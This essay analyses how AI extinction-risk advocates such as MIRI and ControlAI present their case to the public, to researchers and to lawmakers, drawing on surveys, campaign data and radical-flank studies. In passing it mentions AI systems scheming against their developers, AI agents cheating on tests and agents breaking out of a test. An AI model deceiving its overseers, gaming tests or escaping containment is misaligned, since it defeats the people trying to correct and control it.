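MIRI's claim that people in the field say one thing privately and another publicly has some support. *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING* (Angus, 2026) reports that when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. However, a shortage of blunt speakers is a reason for some people to be blunt, not everyone. MIRI gave no evidence that audiences detect manipulation, and audiences may distrust frankness too. In the experiment that compared fearful and hopeful articles, readers found the fearful one less credible.

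MIRI accepted that its bluntness might lead some people to discount its views or stop inviting it to things in the short term. It also asked governments and AI companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and controls they would need to halt dangerous AI development if they ever decided to. A lawmaker can agree to that without agreeing to a shutdown, so even MIRI combined a blunt claim with a fairly moderate request.

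One reader who replied to MIRI appreciated its honesty but disagreed with nearly everything else. This reader put the chance of doom this century below 20% and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80%. They complained that MIRI relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could check before the catastrophe, and they thought it premature to shut down a whole field on that basis. MIRI didn't persuade this reader, but they understood the claim well enough to say where it seemed wrong. Someone who had heard only that AI may be hard to control would have had much less to object to.

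### Speaking without shame

Soares, MIRI's president, thinks speakers often cause the bad reaction they fear. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he argues that people are very good at picking up social cues, so if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful. He thinks listeners will be more receptive to a speaker who remembers that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share the concern. If a listener is dismissive, Soares suggests asking what they know that those people don't.

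Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which you can do politely. A speaker could explain the danger to a senator as they see it, say that he doesn't have to agree, and offer to work with him where their interests overlap. One of Soares's examples of a courageous statement is "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." One of his examples of cowardice is saying that everyone can agree it would be bad for terrorists to make bioweapons with AI, when the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger.

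One commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are idiots, and they may not feel able to ask why anyone would believe such a thing. The commenter tries to signal that some claims, such as "AI is a huge deal", are easier to accept than others, such as the idea that an AI might want to take our stuff. The commenter had learned this partly when somebody criticised a talk they gave for treating weird beliefs as obvious. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

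Another commenter, who doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, still agreed with much of the advice and recommended finding a position you can state with courage, such as that the threat is real and society should do more about it. People who are less pessimistic than Soares can therefore use the advice too, and be confident without exaggerating.

It was also pointed out that the speakers in Soares's good examples mostly say what "I" think, while those in his bad ones tell listeners what "we can all agree" on or what they ought to care about. If so, part of the benefit may come from leaving people free to disagree. Researchers could separate these explanations by having an actor deliver one speech confidently to some audiences and apologetically to others, then changing the wording while keeping the manner the same.

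A speaker can follow Soares's advice and still admit that the claim sounds like science fiction, a suggestion that follows from Grace's signal model. By saying "I know this sounds like a film, and I think it's true", the speaker shows that they understand the listener's reaction without apologising for the belief.

### Who endorsed a blunt book

Soares's main evidence was the response he and Yudkowsky got when they sought endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a stronger statement than the full claim. He gave a fairly candid account of whom they asked:

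| People they approached | Response |
|---|---|
| Famous strangers, such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey | Few replied |
| Media personalities who don't usually endorse books | Many offered an interview instead |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time |
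| People they could reach through a distant connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry | Most endorsed it |

Soares called this "pretty solid evidence" that people are ready to hear about the danger if speakers are blunt. The response from the national security professionals is impressive, and it supports MIRI's hope of reaching advisers who are used to thinking about risk. But seven people is a tiny sample, and Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to approach. The endorsers could also read a whole book of reasons, unlike someone who hears the claim at a student stall. AI researchers and elected officials, whose public support would matter most, generally didn't give it.

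*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached the New York Times bestseller list. The Guardian's reviewer praised how clearly it made its case, while Jacob Aron of New Scientist found it very readable but thought its argument fatally flawed. The blunt title didn't stop the book from getting attention. The sales are harder to interpret, because its co-author Nate Soares had asked people already worried about AI to preorder copies to help it onto the bestseller lists. To learn how many people the book won over, we would need to know how many of its buyers were new to the subject.

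### An evening at Harvard

A survey at one of Soares's talks does separate newcomers from people who already knew the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the responses of the audience at a public event about the book, held at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could cause extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, who raised objections from colleagues and from people in AI safety, for instance that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

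Before and after the event, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate averages. Among the 89 people whose answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers changed their minds the most:

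| How much they knew beforehand | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject.)

None of the 15 people who knew only a little lowered their estimate, which counts against the fear that newcomers will dismiss a blunt claim. But these newcomers had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so most people who respond only to a mild opening had probably stayed away. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the matched group agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey, though the matched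 group included just four undergraduates.

About 180 people came to the event, and 40 of them answered the first survey but not the second. Some may not have bothered, but others may have left because they disliked what they heard. People who stayed might have felt they should report more concern because the speaker wanted them to, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two people reporting the results. He and Kestin acknowledge most of these limits.

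There was no control group either, so we can't tell how a gentler talk would have done. If Soares had begun with AI agents cheating on tests and reached extinction half an hour later, the newcomers' estimates might have risen by 5 points or by 20. The survey suggests that a blunt talk can work on interested newcomers when it comes with nearly an hour of reasons and objections. We can't tell from it whether the audience remembered the reasons a month later or acted on them.

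### What AI researchers would rather read

The ten self-described experts at Harvard were the only group in which nobody raised their estimate. This may be chance. If experts were as likely to raise their estimates as the people who already knew a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would do so. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the objections, particularly the one about language models. They may also have heard Soares's arguments before.

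In an older study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) gave introductory readings to 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each reading, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was. They tended to prefer technical material that machine learning researchers had written for their peers to philosophical arguments.

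The researchers' favourite was *More Is Different for AI*, a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher. Steinhardt argues that larger systems often behave in qualitatively new ways, so engineers should take thought experiments about future AI more seriously than they usually do. The researchers' least favourite was Carlsmith's report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, which sets out the extinction argument premise by premise.

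Researchers may have preferred Steinhardt's piece because it opens gently, with things they already know, but the two readings also differ in length, technical detail and the author's profession. A blunt piece by a machine learning researcher might have done better than either. People can also like an article without changing their mind, or dislike one that worries them for years. Gates and Burns's sample was small, and they did the study when the public had barely heard of language models. It is mainly useful as a reminder that researchers care who is speaking and whether the argument uses concepts they recognise.

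MIRI made a similar judgement, writing that it didn't expect to convince a large majority of recognised AI experts and didn't think it needed to. It still wanted to argue with very technical people, because it thought only they could hold it to a high enough standard. The reader who complained about its analogies was asking for the kind of argument that Gates and Burns's researchers preferred.

Some AI researchers have since become very blunt themselves. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic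 researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

These statements attracted a lot of attention. By 17 September, warnings about AI's risks to humans had started a heated global debate, with the heads of some of the biggest AI companies calling for action and President Trump vehemently opposing it, according to *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026). Like the scientists who signed the 2023 statement, Coxon and Hubinger had credibility in the field they were warning about, and Coxon was leaving the industry.

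### Briefing British lawmakers

The campaign group ControlAI systematically quotes such people. From late 2024, its staff emailed British parliamentarians they had never met, offered them a briefing on extinction risk, and asked them to support a public statement. Andrea (2026), who works there, says the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words", though the briefings were more careful than this phrase might suggest.

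In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez reports that about 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used it for small tasks such as help with a speech. García Martínez found that saying "AI poses an extinction risk" would probably make them ask "How so?", and that a policy adviser from a small nonprofit lacked the authority to answer convincingly. So García Martínez began with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handed over the list of signatories. Some lawmakers were surprised or uncomfortable to see the people building the technology on the list, and this made them curious about the reasons.

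García Martínez next told them in everyday words that AI is "grown, not built", so even its developers don't fully understand how it works. The briefing also covered experiments in which AI systems schemed against their developers, polls showing public support for regulation, and the safety tests required before a bridge opens or a drug goes on sale. García Martínez warned against introducing ideas such as scheming before explaining how AI works.

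ControlAI's opening is blunt, because lawmakers hear about extinction at the start, but it addresses the inferential gap as patiently as any staged one. It also shows that a speaker can begin with the conclusion without beginning with the strangest part of the argument. Quoting experts softens the claim slightly, but ControlAI says openly on its public home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody should be allowed to build it.

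By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI had met supported its campaign. People had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording. A year later, lgonza and a co-author reported that 125 parliamentarians had signed within 16 months, and that about 48.5% of the lawmakers the group met who weren't already supporters signed afterward. Ninety-three of the 125 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

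The conversion rate excludes lawmakers who signed without a meeting and those who never replied to the email. Parliamentarians who agree to a briefing on extinction risk are presumably more open to the idea than those who ignore the invitation. García Martínez also kept writing to people until they answered, so some of the success was due to persistence. The rise from a third to nearly half could have come from better briefings, more alarming news about AI, or the growing list of colleagues who had already signed.

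lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. The raw numbers are less clear:

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Supporters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 3.7 |
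| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

If we count only MPs, ControlAI recruited about three a month, fewer than half as many as the People's Pledge. ControlAI had roughly three people working on the British parliament, which gives about 2.6 signatures per person per month. Zero Hour had one or two, which gives 1.9 to 3.7. Friends of the Earth had far more staff and asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, but its campaign helped produce the Climate Change Act.

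ControlAI started with big disadvantages. It had no contacts in parliament, and almost no sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI, whereas most of the other campaigns were about subjects that MPs already knew well. Those differences make its results impressive, but also make the comparison partly a matter of judgement. Members of Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI, made that judgement. They disclose this conflict of interest and end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

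All eight comparisons involve other subjects, which is the more serious problem for choosing between openings. A useful comparison would be a group that briefed similar lawmakers about pathogens and power grids, then asked for the same signature. If 35% signed after that briefing and 48.5% after ControlAI's, researchers would need about 200 lawmakers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 400 across four countries, so a trial that large is possible.

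### What the lawmakers signed

The statement that British lawmakers signed is three short paragraphs long, and its demands are much smaller than the briefings might suggest. It begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Even a lawmaker who thinks they are wrong can agree that they said this.

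In the next paragraph, the signatories themselves claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". That is a serious warning, but a system could compromise a country's security without killing anyone, for example by breaking into its military networks. The paragraph also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services.

The signatories end with their request, saying Britain can manage the risks if it keeps its promise of "binding regulation" for the most powerful systems. They don't ask for a pause or a ban, and a member of the governing party could justify signing by pointing out that the government had already made the promise.

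So a blunt briefing led to a moderate request. García Martínez regards a signature as acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk, and many signatories probably did take that concern seriously. But we would have to ask them to learn how many accept the full claim. ControlAI has shown that lawmakers can hear about extinction at the start of a meeting and still agree to sign something, which many people in AI policy had doubted. By comparison, SB 1047's public supporters stressed pathogens and power grids while asking for a law rather than a signature.

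Asking lawmakers to sign this statement is an honest way to ask for less than you want, like the campaign for a $15 minimum wage. A lawmaker who signs after a ControlAI briefing knows why ControlAI wanted the signature and can infer that it might ask for more later.

### From regulation to a ban

ControlAI did come back with a larger request. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of its supporters, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it and to seek an international agreement. According to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026), 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service backed their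 letter, which ControlAI published.

This looks like the foot-in-the-door technique, with a promise of regulation first and a ban later. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the earlier statement, about three quarters of the statement's Westminster supporters would have gone on to support the ban. But some of the letter's signatories may have been new, and circumstances had changed. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its agents had broken out of a test, and Coxon resigned on the day Sobel introduced the bill.

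The government said it didn't support the bill, and Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law. ControlAI's supporters have had more success getting parliament to discuss the subject. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports the campaign, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. Davies (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that, before the debate, Lake cited a recent warning from an Anthropic engineer that superintelligence could pose an existential threat within this decade. Lake attributed the extinction claim to an expert, just as García Martínez had. García Martínez advises campaigners to give lawmakers points they can repeat in their own words, and a quotation from an insider is about the easiest point to repeat.

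The published British total hasn't grown much. Fortune (2026) put it at more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's home page gives the same figure. The most recent growth has been in Canada. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, reports that one person had briefed over 135 Canadian lawmakers by late November, for at least half an hour each. More than 40 publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement.

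If nearly all of those 40 had received a briefing, the Canadian rate is about 30%, compared with nearly half in Britain. lgonza describes the Canadian campaign as one to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and this bolder request may be putting some lawmakers off. The Canadian campaign is also much younger, and the British rate was about a third after the first few months. British lawmakers may also be easier to recruit.

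In the United States, ControlAI openly asks for a global prohibition. It says it doesn't support policies that fail to address extinction, and gives a moratorium on data centres as an example. That makes it harder to ally with the townspeople who signed petitions against data centres, many of whom care about electricity bills. The group reports more than 100 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, but people can attend a briefing without supporting the proposal or saying what they think of it.

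### Whether blunt groups help moderate ones

Even a blunt group that persuades few people might change how the public sees the rest of its movement. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if the radicals make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison, and negative if they discredit the whole movement. Herbert Haines introduced the idea in the 1980s in research on the American civil rights movement, where moderate organisations received more outside funding as more radical ones became prominent. MIRI hopes to shatter the Overton window, which would help moderate groups in a similar way by making their proposals look less extreme.

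Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran the most relevant experiments, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They told 2,772 people about a moderate group in either the animal rights or the climate movement, and varied what people learned about a more radical group in the same movement. The radical group might have an extreme agenda, use extreme tactics such as destroying property, or both.

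People supported the moderate group more when the radicals used extreme tactics. The moderates' description hadn't changed, but they seemed less radical by contrast, and people identified with them more. An extreme agenda didn't have this effect.

That weakens the idea that MIRI helps moderate groups by asking for a shutdown. MIRI's demands are radical, but its tactics are books, interviews and meetings, and it has said that it isn't investing in protests. In the experiments, moderates looked better because of the radical groups' tactics, not their demands. PauseAI does protest, but a march with signs and a comic sketch is much less radical than destroying property.

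There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, working with Social Change Lab, compared surveys from before and after Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway in November 2022. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. But they might have become more interested in climate change for some other reason and noticed both groups as a result. This study, too, looked at a disruptive tactic.

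AI risk differs from these cases because MIRI and a moderate AI group may disagree about the facts, and the public may not know whom to believe. Climate groups that disagree about blocking roads mostly agree about the science, which the public has heard many times. If people decide that a prediction of human extinction is ridiculous, they may also distrust a group that warns of loss of control, since the reasoning is similar. The newcomer who was put off by paperclips made a similar complaint about effective altruism.

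British politics in the autumn of 2026 looks a little like a positive flank effect. The government rejected the proposed ban in September, and by the end of November the prime minister was calling for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. That principle sounds moderate next to a ban. But the AI Security Institute had just warned him that nobody knows how to make models behave reliably, which would be reason enough to act without pressure from campaigners.

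People sometimes use the radical flank effect to defend having some groups state the full claim while others talk about pathogens and jobs. This can be honest if the groups believe different things. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 2% and the risk of an engineered pandemic is 20% should spend more time on pandemics, whatever MIRI is doing. It is harder to defend if the moderate group privately agrees with the blunt one and benefits from seeming not to. A lawmaker may eventually ask the moderate adviser whether they agree with the people who say AI could kill everyone. An adviser who does agree will have to say so, and will then lose any advantage the contrast gave.

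It would be safer for groups to differ in what they ask for than in what they say about extinction. MIRI can ask for a shutdown and another group can ask for safety tests, while both give the same answer about extinction. Researchers could check whether this helps by adapting Simpson, Willer and Feinberg's experiment. They would tell half the participants about MIRI's call for a shutdown, then show all of them a proposal for safety testing and compare how many in each half support it. They could then repeat the experiment with a moderate group that openly says AI could kill everyone, to see whether hearing about MIRI's call first still affects support for the tests.
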